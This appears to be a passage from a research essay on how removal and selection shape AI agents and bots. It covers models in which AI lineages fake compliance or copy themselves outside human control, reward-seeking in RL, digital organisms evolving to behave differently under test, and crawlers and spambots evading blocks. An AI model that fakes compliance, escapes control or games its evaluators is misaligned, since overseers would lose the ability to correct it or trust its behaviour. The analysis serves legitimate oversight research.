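In the example, humans must target their help correctly at least 74% of the time, even when the lineage cannot restore itself. With perfect targeting, service disappears once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches 53% of the human capacity to restore it. If failures occur in only 2% of generations, the required accuracy rises to 86% and the limit on self-restoration falls to 20%. A lineage that rarely fails benefits less from human help with recovery, so making AI infrastructure more reliable would,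 in this model, weaken the incentive to serve people.

These figures assume that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently, which lets the lineage keep a mixture. But copies of one model with the same instructions may well all act the same way. Lo and Zhao find that, in that extreme case, selection favors either full service or none. With the example's numbers, full service requires a targeting accuracy of about 88% if the lineage cannot restore itself, or, if targeting is perfect, a self-restoration capacity below about 16% of human capacity. I expect AI agents to be closer to this case than to full independence.

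A lineage can become less dependent on people in two ways. First, it can use part of its output to restore itself instead of serving humans. In the example, this becomes advantageous once each unit of output used this way produces more than ten units of restoration, and service then drops abruptly to zero. Second, the lineage can grow. If humans can restore only a fixed total, each instance's share shrinks as the population grows, and the incentive to serve fades without any change in technology. This is permanent only if the population can keep growing without human help.

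Human targeting may not last either. Finding out which instances were helpful takes effort, while everyone benefits from better-behaved AI. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who target and those who help indiscriminately. If the benefits are shared equally, targeters always do worse, and targeting dies out however common it was at the start. If targeters keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it to change how AI behaves.

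This result assumes that targeting is a heritable human trait that spreads through differences in population growth, which is hard to believe literally. But free riding can happen without heredity. A hosting company that pays staff to identify abusive agents bears the whole cost while its competitors get some of the benefit, so it could drop the checks within a quarter. The model also leaves out laws and contracts, which could make companies share the cost.

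Selection may also favour some service to humans, but not enough for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao add a simple model of human population growth, in which serving instances help people and self-directed ones harm them, and calculate the share of service that human survival requires. They draw 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they consider illustrative. When a lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours enough service in only 2.4% of draws. The figure rises to 36.4% if, in normal times, humans also give the instances they favour a bonus worth 20% of an instance's output. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody has good data on how often such shared failures occur.

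### When penalties favour faking

Humans can also restrict AI directly, by refusing to deploy it or denying it computing power. This part of Lo and Zhao's model is the closest to platform removal. Evaluators cut the copying of any instance they judge to be self-directed by a fraction π, and they make mistakes in both directions at a rate ε. Four types compete, and their growth, as a fraction of *m*, is as follows:

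- Self-directed instances accept the risk of a penalty and grow by 1 − (1 − ε)π.
- Compliant instances really serve humans and grow by (1 − *c*)(1 − επ).
- Display instances pay a cost *c*<sub>D</sub> to look compliant and grow by 1 − *c*<sub>D</sub>.
- Escape instances pay a cost *c*<sub>E</sub> to copy themselves outside the channels that humans control and grow by 1 − *c*<sub>E</sub>.

Compliance beats all three alternatives only if the penalty lies in a band:

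*c*/(1 − 2ε + *c*ε) < π < [min(*c*<sub>D</sub>, *c*<sub>E</sub>) − *c*]/[ε(1 − *c*)]

In Lo and Zhao's example, serving takes 10%, faking 15% and escaping 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. The band then runs from about 12% to 56%.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
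| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

If the penalty is too light, instances lose less by accepting it than by serving people. A penalty that is too heavy makes faking the better strategy, because compliant instances lose so much to false accusations. If the rate of false accusations in this example fell below about 5.6%, compliance would win even if evaluators stopped all copying by the instances they flagged. No penalty would work if that rate were above about 27%, or if instances lost less by faking than by serving.

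The result also assumes that fakers are never caught. If evaluators flagged them as often as they wrongly flagged compliant instances, faking would never win, because it takes more resources, and in this example the upper limit would disappear. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for bot accounts, where heavy removal gave evasion no advantage if the detector caught both types equally well. Lo and Zhao add an honest option. A platform that often bans openly labelled, rule-abiding bots by mistake gives their developers a reason to stop labelling them, and harsher bans strengthen that reason.

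This part of the model leaves out shared failures and rewards, and it gives each of the four types a fixed penalty. A real evader might find a trick with a smaller penalty, which would lower the upper limit, while a better detector would raise it.

The effect of ending control depends on which type had been winning. If the display type had been winning, the population was already self-directed and only stops looking compliant. If the compliant type had been winning, the share of service to humans moves towards whatever level the remaining human responses favour, which is zero without targeting or rewards. For example, if serving humans reduces copying by 5% per generation and failures are rare, a fully compliant type shrinks to about 8% of its former size relative to the self-directed type after 50 generations.

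The decline can be much slower if some targeting remains. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which the long-run share of service was 48%, 20% and 38%. The average share was still at least 87% over the first 50 AI generations after control ended, so an inspection in that period would have greatly overstated the long-run share. The median time to get close to the long-run share ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. At three months per generation, 600 generations would take 150 years, and few of the model's settings would stay fixed for that long. The decline also requires self-directed types to be present. If control had eliminated them all, selection could not bring them back without a new source of variation.

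### Selection during training

Lo and Zhao treat training and deployment as a single generation, so their model cannot separate traits an AI acquires in training from traits that spread after release. Reinforcement learning is itself a kind of selection. An AI attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and checks it across several models and training pipelines. The method is meant to identify which pressures spread unwanted traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the traits afterwards. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing,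 more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly found that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. This is probably because a general strategy like reward-seeking earns reward on every task, while a trick for one task earns reward only on that task.

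The simplest equation for this kind of change is the replicator equation from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share *x* of attempts and earns *d* more reward on average than its alternatives, each round of training changes the share by roughly

Δ*x* = *k* × *x*(1 − *x*) × *d*

where *k* reflects how fast the model learns. A behaviour that appears in half of all attempts therefore changes about 25 times as fast as one with the same advantage that appears in 1% of them. A behaviour that never appears cannot spread at all.

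The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested equations of this type. The model's developers fitted the learning constant to a single training run and predicted how much each component of the reward would improve in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They could also predict whether a given reward function would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began. This is unusually good evidence of selection because the developers knew the starting mix, controlled the pressure and could repeat the process.

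The evidence for reward-seeking itself is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it increased during the training of an OpenAI model. They had taught copies from different stages of training that the grader would reward one behavior and that another authority, such as the users, wanted a different one. Later copies more often chose the behavior the grader would reward. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that reward-seeking doesn't always increase during training.

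Selection in training differs from selection after release in several ways that matter for survival:

- The variants in training are attempts by one model, and a low score deletes nothing. It shifts the model's weights, which can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks as well. After release, the variants are running agents or whole lineages, and platforms and operators can actually remove them.
- In training, a developer chooses the score. After release, many people choose for different reasons, and an agent may last simply because nobody notices it.
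- If a thousand accounts run the same model, a purge cannot select among weights, because the weights are identical. It can only select among prompts, settings and posting habits. The weights change when someone trains or adopts another model.

An agent on the internet may therefore be evasive because of its training, later selection or an operator's instructions. We cannot determine which by observing the agent after its release.

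### Parasites in Tierra

In experiments with digital organisms, programs copy themselves without an operator. The best known is Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built around 1990. It ran in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, according to Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), a university magazine article. Ray put in one hand-written program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. Random changes to the code provided variation. Programs competed for processor time and memory, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper killed old or defective programs.

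Shorter programs took less time to copy, so they spread. Some were only 45 instructions long and had lost the code for copying. These parasites reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code. Ray had not written any parasites, but he had allowed programs to run each other's code.

According to an account of the experiment in the archive of Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology, the parasites copied themselves faster than their hosts but did not take over. As parasites became common, the hosts declined, and many parasites could no longer find one. When Ray's system ran without mutations, the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

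Mutations made some hosts immune to parasites. The original program measured its own size and location once and kept that information for all later copies. Immune hosts did not keep it and measured themselves again for each copy. A parasite that ran their code lost the record of its own size and location, so it could not copy itself. Later parasites overcame this immunity, and "hyper-parasites" evolved that exploited the parasites.

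Tierra shows that an arms race can arise without a programmer planning it. It is weaker evidence about surviving attempts at removal, because the reaper followed fixed rules and did not look for parasites. The parasites exploited other programs but had no detector to evade. The immune hosts are closer to bots that evade a filter, since attacks favored the variants that could resist them. These hosts also used processor time to measure themselves repeatedly, so immunity was presumably a disadvantage when parasites were rare.

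### Playing dead in Avida

A later system, Avida, produced a much closer parallel to evasion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers, includes one from computer scientist Charles Ofria. Organisms in Avida copy themselves, and they can get extra processor time to copy faster by performing small computing tasks. To study how they coped with high mutation rates, Ofria needed to stop them from getting faster.

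After each mutation, Ofria's system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Speeds in the main population stayed level for a while, then began to rise anyway.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore looked harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly in the main world. Mutants that happened to stop copying on those inputs survived the screening and passed the response to their descendants, without any organism understanding that it was being tested. Language models can also behave differently when tested, but some can recognise a test from what they know about testing.

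Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main world. This helped, but speeds kept rising because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test and so passing it. If ten such mutants arose, the chance that at least one would pass was 99.9%. If each mutant had instead faced ten independent tests, its chance of passing them all would have been about one in a thousand. A single test is weak protection against erratic behaviour, even if it is perfectly realistic.

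The method that finally worked tracked copying speed along each lineage in the main world and deleted any organism that copied faster than its ancestors. The equivalent for a platform would be to judge accounts more on what they do over time than on a check at sign-up.

Ofria's case is the most direct evidence here that removal leads to evasion, because it combined inheritance with imperfect screening. But it is an anecdote from a collection of surprises and has no comparison group. Researchers who screened organisms and saw no evasion would have had no story to contribute, so the case shows that evasion can evolve this way but not how often it does.

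### Built-in copying

The organisms in Tierra and Avida could copy themselves from the beginning. On the internet, a program that copies itself needs another machine to run on, and often an account, a password or money. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about how likely an AI agent is to acquire the ability to copy itself, which is the step that would move AI from a breeder scenario towards an ecosystem one.

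The designers also made evolution easy. Ray chose an instruction set in which a randomly altered program often still worked, whereas most random changes to ordinary software do nothing useful or break it. His programs could run their neighbours' code, which modern operating systems generally prevent. The researcher also sets the mutation rate, so how quickly parasites or evasion appear in a simulation does not indicate how long they would take to appear elsewhere. Neither experiment tests programs that can write working code themselves, as AI agents can.

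Neither world had operators. Nobody in Tierra could decide that parasites weren't worth running, rewrite them overnight or copy a trick from a competitor. Ofria also had unusual advantages as a defender. He could inspect every organism, rerun the experiment and trace each organism's ancestry, but he still needed three attempts to stop the evasion. A platform sees only the accounts it hosts and usually doesn't know which of them share an operator or a code base, so it could not easily apply his fix.

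## Web crawlers: evidence from server logs

Web servers log every request they receive, which makes crawlers easier to study than most software agents. Each entry records the visitor's internet address, the page requested and the user agent, a short text meant to identify the visitor's software. For example, the user agent of OpenAI's crawler for training data includes the name GPTBot. The user agent does not prove the visitor's identity, because an operator can set it to anything, including the name of an ordinary browser or someone else's crawler. Some companies therefore publish the addresses their crawlers use, so that site owners can check whether a visitor is genuine.

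### Rules and blocks

The requests in a robots.txt file can apply to all crawlers or only to named ones, and cover one directory or the whole site. Some files also include a requested delay between pages. Removal starts with active blocking, in which the server, or a company that handles its traffic, refuses to send the page or sends a CAPTCHA or fake content instead. A blocked crawler keeps running but can no longer read that site, so survival for crawlers is partly a matter of how much of the web they can still read.

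Site owners who block crawlers often don't mention them in robots.txt. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, visited the 10,000 most popular sites of October 2024 under an ordinary browser's name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 1,433 of them blocked the Anthropic names. Only 35 of those had rules for these crawlers in robots.txt, so a study of robots.txt files alone would miss most of the blocking.

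### One site, four sets of rules

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how crawlers respond when a site changes its robots.txt rules. They logged visits to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days and found 130 bots that identified themselves by name. On one busy site, they used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The original allowed nearly everything, the second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third limited most bots to a single directory, and the fourth banned most bots completely.

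A bot's score for the delay was the share of gaps between its requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Its score for the stricter rules was the share of its requests that went to permitted pages, including robots.txt.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| AI training-data crawlers | 0.560 | 0.352 | 0.771 |
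| AI search crawlers | 0.895 | 0.673 | 0.348 |
| Crawlers for search marketing | 0.645 | 0.832 | 0.639 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.777 | 0.365 | 0.186 |
| Browsers run by scripts | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |
| Average of all types | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |

The three columns are not really comparable, though Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. Many bots left 30 seconds between requests even before the delay rule took effect, and a visitor that came only once counted as compliant. Anthropic's ClaudeBot did not significantly change its pace under the delay rule but made no forbidden requests under either of the stricter rules.

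Compliance with the full ban is particularly hard to measure. A crawler that read the ban once and never came back left almost no visits to count, and the researchers dropped bots with fewer than five visits under any version. The most compliant crawlers may therefore be missing from the data, a form of survivorship bias.

The low score for search engine crawlers is also doubtful, because the university exempted eight bots, including Googlebot, from the two strictest rules. Kim and colleagues list five search crawlers individually. Four scored above 0.92 under the full ban, and the fifth, Yandex's, was exempt.

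The scores for AI assistants match those of ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when someone using ChatGPT asks about them. ChatGPT-User's behavior changed little under the one-directory rule, but under the full ban it requested only robots.txt. GPTBot's score also rose, from 0.305 to 1.000. Some other crawlers may not have read the new rules in time, since fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread robots.txt every week.

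The experiment did not punish bots for breaking the rules. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, scored 0.000 under the one-directory rule and 0.028 under the full ban, and neither rule could stop it from coming back. The results show that crawlers differ in how well they obey, but not whether obeying affects how long they last.

### Where the studies disagree

Liu and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they set up two websites that banned AI crawlers in robots.txt and monitored the sites for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed the ban. Bytespider read the ban but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading robots.txt.

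Much of the difference comes from which crawlers each study sampled. Most of Liu and colleagues' nine crawlers belonged to large companies, while Kim and colleagues also counted scripts and obscure bots. When Liu and colleagues tested 23 crawlers that outside developers had connected to ChatGPT, 20 never requested robots.txt. The two studies' results mostly match for the best-known crawlers under a full ban. Amazonbot, ClaudeBot and GPTBot obeyed the ban, and Bytespider didn't.

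The two studies disagree about Apple's Applebot, which scored 0.043 under the university's ban but obeyed Liu and colleagues' ban. Applebot may have been following an older copy of the university's rules, whereas the test sites had their ban from the start. Impostors could also have been using Applebot's name. Neither study shows which explanation, if either, is correct.

In March 2025, ChatGPT-User probably obeyed robots.txt files that closed a whole site but ignored those that closed only part of one. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, describes a test that month in which they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in a directory that their robots.txt file put off limits. The server log shows that ChatGPT-User read the file and fetched the page within the same second. Liu and colleagues closed a whole site, asked ChatGPT to visit it, and saw it stop. Kim and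 colleagues found the same difference between full and partial bans.

Cui and colleagues' other evidence is weaker because it does not come from logs. They asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five sites that restricted its fetcher, and its answers were right 36% to 60% of the time. Some of those answers could have come from other websites. They also showed that language models could reproduce sentences from sites that banned AI crawlers. For the newer models, the sentences dated from before 10 May 2023. OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until that August, so a crawler could have collected the sentences before any site banned GPTBot by name.

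### Crawlers that sites want

Site owners favour crawlers that benefit them. Cui and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files and compared the directories each bot may enter with those open to bots in general. The best-treated bots mostly belonged to major search engines, while crawlers from AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were treated relatively badly.

Google's crawler has a further advantage because it does two jobs. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks it to keep its content out of AI models may disappear from search results. Google lets site owners refuse the training use with a special name in robots.txt, but Liu and colleagues point out that owners cannot enforce that refusal by blocking the crawler. A crawler that does unwanted work is harder to remove if it also does something site owners want.

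These patterns alone don't show that sites tolerate crawlers for being useful, since the big search engines are also older and better known. Sites that lifted their bans provide better evidence. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues tracked stopped banning GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, and some of those deals required ChatGPT to link to the publishers' pages. GPTBot identified itself by the same name before and after the deals, so the most likely reason for the change is what the publishers got in return. This is the closest these studies come to testing why sites tolerate crawlers. The test is imperfect because the publisher Future also lifted its bans, although its chief executive said it had no partnership with OpenAI.

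*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, reports that site owners explicitly forbid GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler, and also explicitly allow it more often. Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a site's traffic. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) cites a comparison by Zhao and Berman, in which large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers had less traffic than those that did not. The publishers that block may differ in other ways, but believing that blocking reduces traffic would be enough to make owners hesitate.

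This kind of tolerance resembles the targeted human support in Lo and Zhao's model, where the service crawlers provide here is visitors and licence fees. It depends on site owners knowing what each crawler does, and they often don't. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 sites that fully blocked GPTBot but gave full access to CCBot, whose operator, Common Crawl, supplies training data to many AI developers.

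### Crawlers that pass for visitors

A crawler that nobody recognises doesn't need anyone's goodwill, like a social media account that imitates a person. There is much less evidence about these crawlers. In Kim and colleagues' logs, known bots made 42% of the visits. The other 58% came from people and undeclared crawlers, which the researchers could not tell apart.

The researchers could check the named bots for impostors. If more than 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated its visits from rarely used networks as suspicious. They found such visits for 18 bots. The numbers were small (33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits, for example), but the university had filtered out some impostors before their visits reached the logs.

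The best-known accusation of undeclared crawling came in August 2025 from Cloudflare, which was already blocking AI crawlers for many of its customers. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues tested Perplexity, an AI answer engine. They registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. Perplexity could still describe the pages' content.

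According to Cloudflare, when Perplexity's requests were blocked, others followed that used an ordinary browser's name and came from addresses Perplexity had not published. Cloudflare estimated this hidden traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher stopped when robots.txt disallowed it and when it was blocked.

Perplexity replied that its assistant visits pages to answer a particular user's question and that Cloudflare could not tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. Perplexity also said that the hidden traffic belonged to Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. PC Gamer quoted Perplexity as saying it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, which is at most 1.5% of the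 number Cloudflare had reported.

If Perplexity is right about Browserbase, Cloudflare's estimate of the volume is far too high. But that would not explain how Perplexity could describe unindexed pages after Cloudflare had blocked both of its declared crawlers. Fetching a page for a user differs from crawling in bulk, and Cui and colleagues note that Perplexity openly says its user-triggered fetcher does not follow robots.txt. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about robots.txt, but not to the charge that Perplexity changed names after being blocked. Daring Fireball (2025) raised a similar objection, citing Cloudflare's test of ChatGPT, which also fetches pages for users.

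Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the accusation because it sells protection against bots, which the post advertises. Outsiders also could not check the traffic logs behind its estimate. The test makes some undeclared fetching likely, but the scale of that fetching remains uncertain.

If Cloudflare's account is correct, Perplexity's operators chose to evade blocking, so the evasion did not arise through selection among many crawlers. In response, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and gave all its customers a way to block the hidden traffic. When a block worked, Perplexity still answered from other sources, but less specifically.

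### What an honest name costs

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how much access a crawler loses by naming itself. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 different names, keeping the software and the address the same. They counted a refusal only if the site served the same page to a visitor that called itself Chrome.

| Name given | Sites that refused |
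|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages for users) | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages for users) | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| GPTBot (collects training data) | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot (collects training data) | 27.8% |

Many sites may have refused Chen and colleagues' crawlers because they only imitated those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. To check, the researchers used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their copy of Claude-User. It retrieved 77% of them and declined to fetch another 14% for reasons such as robots.txt. The sites blocked only 2%.

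In the earlier model of bot accounts, evasion spreads if its cost is below 1 − *p*/*q*. The model can be applied to crawlers by treating access as survival and assuming that every site is worth the same to an operator. A crawler that calls itself Claude-User without proof keeps access to about 82% of the sites that would serve a browser, so evasion pays if it costs less than about 18% of the operator's earnings. If the 77% figure holds across sites, the real Claude-User fetcher loses only about 4% of those sites, and evasion would pay only if it cost less than about 4% of earnings. A company that could lose its verified status, as Perplexity did, has even less reason to evade.

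Current blocking rewards honesty mainly in operators who can prove who they are, which small operators and researchers usually can't do. When software that used AI names identified itself as Chrome instead, between 61% and 69% of the refusals disappeared. Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* argues that agents will identify themselves only if sites do not harm them indiscriminately for doing so. Browserbase has an obvious interest in saying this, but Chen and colleagues' figures support it.

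Site owners do not always choose these blocks themselves. Cloudflare and Akamai, a company in the same business, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Akamai's customers often refused any bot, and 32% of their sites refused the unknown one. Among Cloudflare's customers, an unfamiliar name was much safer than a well-known one, as only 0.9% of sites refused the unknown bot but 27% refused ChatGPT-User. Of all refusals to AI fetchers, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt files did not forbid them, so a crawler that obeyed those files would still have met most of these blocks.

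Paid access could resolve this conflict, but it is still rare. Only 3.9% of the refusals sent to crawlers with AI names were requests for payment.

Hiding doesn't always work either. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026) ran six AI agents on test websites with various defences. Some got past every defence, but the researchers could tell all six apart from human visitors by combining clues from the network connection and the browser. Attempts at stealth often made an agent easier to spot. Undeclared agents may therefore survive mainly because most sites don't check closely, and they would lose that advantage if the large companies that handle web traffic adopted such checks.

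### Signed identities

A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let every crawler operator prove its identity. The operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs each request, and the website uses the key to check the signature. Other crawlers then can't impersonate the operator just by using its name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the method for the Internet Engineering Task Force. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which would benefit from the standard because it already checks signatures for its customers. According to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, the task force's working group adopted the draft in September 2026, but it is not yet a published standard.

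A valid signature identifies who sent a request but does not guarantee access. Akamai lets its customers allow, delay, challenge or block signed requests. A signature also does not show what kind of program sent the request, since a simple script could use an AI agent's credentials, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

Signatures should help operators whom sites would welcome if they could recognise them, but would do little for a training crawler that sites already recognise and do not want. Among less popular sites that use Cloudflare, Chen and colleagues found that 25% refused GPTBot and only 9% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests that some sites have rules aimed specifically at training crawlers. If signatures make such rules more reliable, unwanted crawlers will have more reason to hide. Chen and colleagues tested a verified fetcher but not a verified training crawler, so nobody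 yet knows how much proof of identity would help a training crawler.

### Following the same crawlers over time

Most of these studies are snapshots, so they show that obedient, disobedient and undeclared crawlers exist at the same time, but not that one kind is replacing another. Chen and colleagues repeated their measurements after four to five days and found that 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred. This makes the figures reliable, but the interval is far too short to see operators respond. The histories in Liu and colleagues and in Cui and colleagues cover about two years, but they track websites' rules, not the crawlers.

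Kim and colleagues came closest to following the same crawlers, watching 26 bots under every version of robots.txt. They saw individual bots change their behaviour within weeks, which is different from some bots dying out while others spread. They did not block any bots to see how their operators would respond.

Longer records exist for crawlers that identify themselves. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare data to track each company's share of requests from verified bots. Anthropic's share had fallen to 7.29% by September 2026, and OpenAI's fell below Microsoft's that month. These shares measure relative activity, so a company's share can fall just because another company's crawler made more requests. They also exclude undeclared traffic, so a crawler that stopped identifying itself would look the same as one that its operator had switched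 off.

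## Social media bots: evidence from account removals

Anyone who looks up a suspended social media account can see that it is gone, whereas outsiders rarely find out when a website blocks a crawler. Researchers can therefore count the bots that a platform removed and the ones it missed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Twitter, now called X, and most of it dates from before 2023, when the company ended free access to its data.

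### Who counts as a bot

Outsiders can't see whether a person or a program runs an account, so researchers must infer it. Botometer compares more than 1,000 features of an account with those of accounts that people have already labelled. According to *Social Bots* (2023), Botometer's score is the fraction of the classifier's decision trees that label the account a bot, though it is easy to misread as a probability. There is no official cut-off score for calling an account a bot, so two studies can count different numbers of bots among the same accounts.

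Other researchers look for accounts that act together. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, collected nearly 1,000 accounts that retweeted each post by a candidate for mayor of Rome within minutes. They also bought 3,351 fake followers from three online shops. These labels are more reliable, but they cover only campaigns that somebody noticed.

Even an account confidently labeled a bot may not have been one for its entire existence. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019) suggests that some bots behind fake trending topics in Turkey were hijacked accounts of real people. If Twitter suspended one of these, the data would record the removal of a bot, even though a person had opened the account and perhaps still used it.

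### What a suspension records

Twitter's API returned one error code for accounts that Twitter had suspended and another for accounts that their owners had deleted. Researchers could use these codes to separate platform removal from some cases of abandonment, but not all, because many operators stop posting without deleting their accounts.

Elmas tested whether accounts that stop tweeting can be counted as removed. In August 2026 he looked up 5,000 accounts that people had checked with Botometer between 2020 and 2023. After the check, half had stopped appearing in a 1% sample of public tweets and half had kept appearing. Twitter had suspended 11.0% of the accounts that stopped appearing and 13.3% of the others, so a study that treats inactive accounts as removed could draw the opposite of the correct conclusion about which accounts survive.

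The date of a suspension can also mislead. In *Twitter Newcomers* (2023), Cola, Mazza and Tesconi followed 510,841 accounts from seconds after their registration in April 2020. In the first three weeks, 82% of suspensions came on an account's 16th day, but almost none of those accounts had done anything since their first day. Twitter had probably frozen them long before it suspended them.

Not every suspended account is a bot. In *On Twitter Purge*, Chowdhury, Allen and colleagues (2020) identified 2.4 million accounts that Twitter suspended in August 2018, and many of these had posted about politics rather than spam. More than 60% were over two years old, but this is weak evidence that such accounts usually last long, because the sample excludes accounts removed in earlier purges. The 2.4 million also included 54,266 nearly identical accounts created in July 2014 that had no posts. They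 lasted four years, perhaps because they gave nobody a reason to remove them.

### Bots that passed for people

Cresci and colleagues focused on what they called social spambots, which had detailed profiles and posted mostly harmless material with some promotion. The researchers checked how many were still on Twitter and compared them with genuine users and simpler bots.

| Group | Average year of creation | Still on Twitter | Suspended |
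|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 2011 | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| Social spambots promoting a politician | 2012 | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| Social spambots promoting a phone app | 2014 | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| Social spambots promoting Amazon products | 2011 | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Older collection of simple spambots | 2009 | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| Simple spambots posting scam links | 2014 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Fake followers | 2012 | 25.4% | 73.5% |

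People did no better than Twitter at identifying bots. Cresci and colleagues paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, with three users judging each one. The majority verdict was right for 91% of simple spambots but only 24% of social spambots.

Looking human may well have helped these bots survive, but this evidence does not establish that it did. The groups also differed in how much harm they did. Users have reason to complain about a scam link, but they mostly just scroll past an advertisement for a phone app. The older collection survived quite well without looking especially human. The researchers also discovered the social spambots while they were active, so the table leaves out any that Twitter had already caught.

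Twitter had suspended none of the Amazon bots, even though BotOrNot, the public tool that later became Botometer, recognised 95% of them. This suggests that these bots didn't survive by being undetectable. Twitter may have needed stronger evidence to avoid banning real users, or it may not have cared much about the advertisements. BotOrNot recognised only 21% of the politician's bots.

An operator can make each account look human and still leave a pattern that shows up when the accounts are compared. This made both groups easy to find. A method that looked for long shared sequences of actions found 97% of the politician's bots and 86% of the Amazon group.

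Elmas's data are consistent with the table. The estimated suspension rate generally rose with the Botometer score, ranging from 6.5% to 23.3% across score groups. Many of the low-scoring accounts presumably belonged to people, though, so this is weak evidence about which bots survive.

### Did the bots change?

If operators learn from removals, their bots should look more human over time. Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025), in *Bots Don't Sit Still*, measured ten features for each year from 2009 to 2020 in 2.8 million tweets from 2,615 promotional bots. The number of languages fell, and the other nine features increased: original tweets, retweets, replies, links, hashtags, repeated text, sentiment, emojis, and images or video.

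Later bots looked more human in some ways. They replied more often than the earliest bots, which rarely replied to anyone, and used a wider range of emojis. But repeated text also increased, and at least one recent post had 206 hashtags.

The counts are totals for the whole sample, so they would rise if more of the bots were active in later years, even if no bot changed. The statistical tests are also inconclusive, because they use only twelve yearly figures and a test that could have ruled out a constant level did so for only two features, retweets and emojis.

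Alzahrani and colleagues also compared three generations of bots, grouped by the year of their first tweet in the data. Bots that started in 2013–2016 were the most active, and about 57% of their posts contained links. Those from 2017–2020 posted less but used more images. Of 153 pairs of features, such as several hashtags and an image, 52 were at least moderately correlated in the first generation, 92 in the second and 128 in the third. Later bots apparently combined features in more regular ways, which might make a single post more convincing but a group of bots easier to recognise.

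Newer generations of bots differed from older ones, but the researchers did not compare individual accounts before and after, so the differences don't show that any account adapted. The generations themselves are uncertain because the researchers say they collected at most the latest 3,200 tweets from each account, which can make a busy old account look new. One group averages over 7,000 tweets per account, so the limit can't have applied everywhere. The limit could also make busy accounts look short-lived, and the study's short-lived bots were its busiest.

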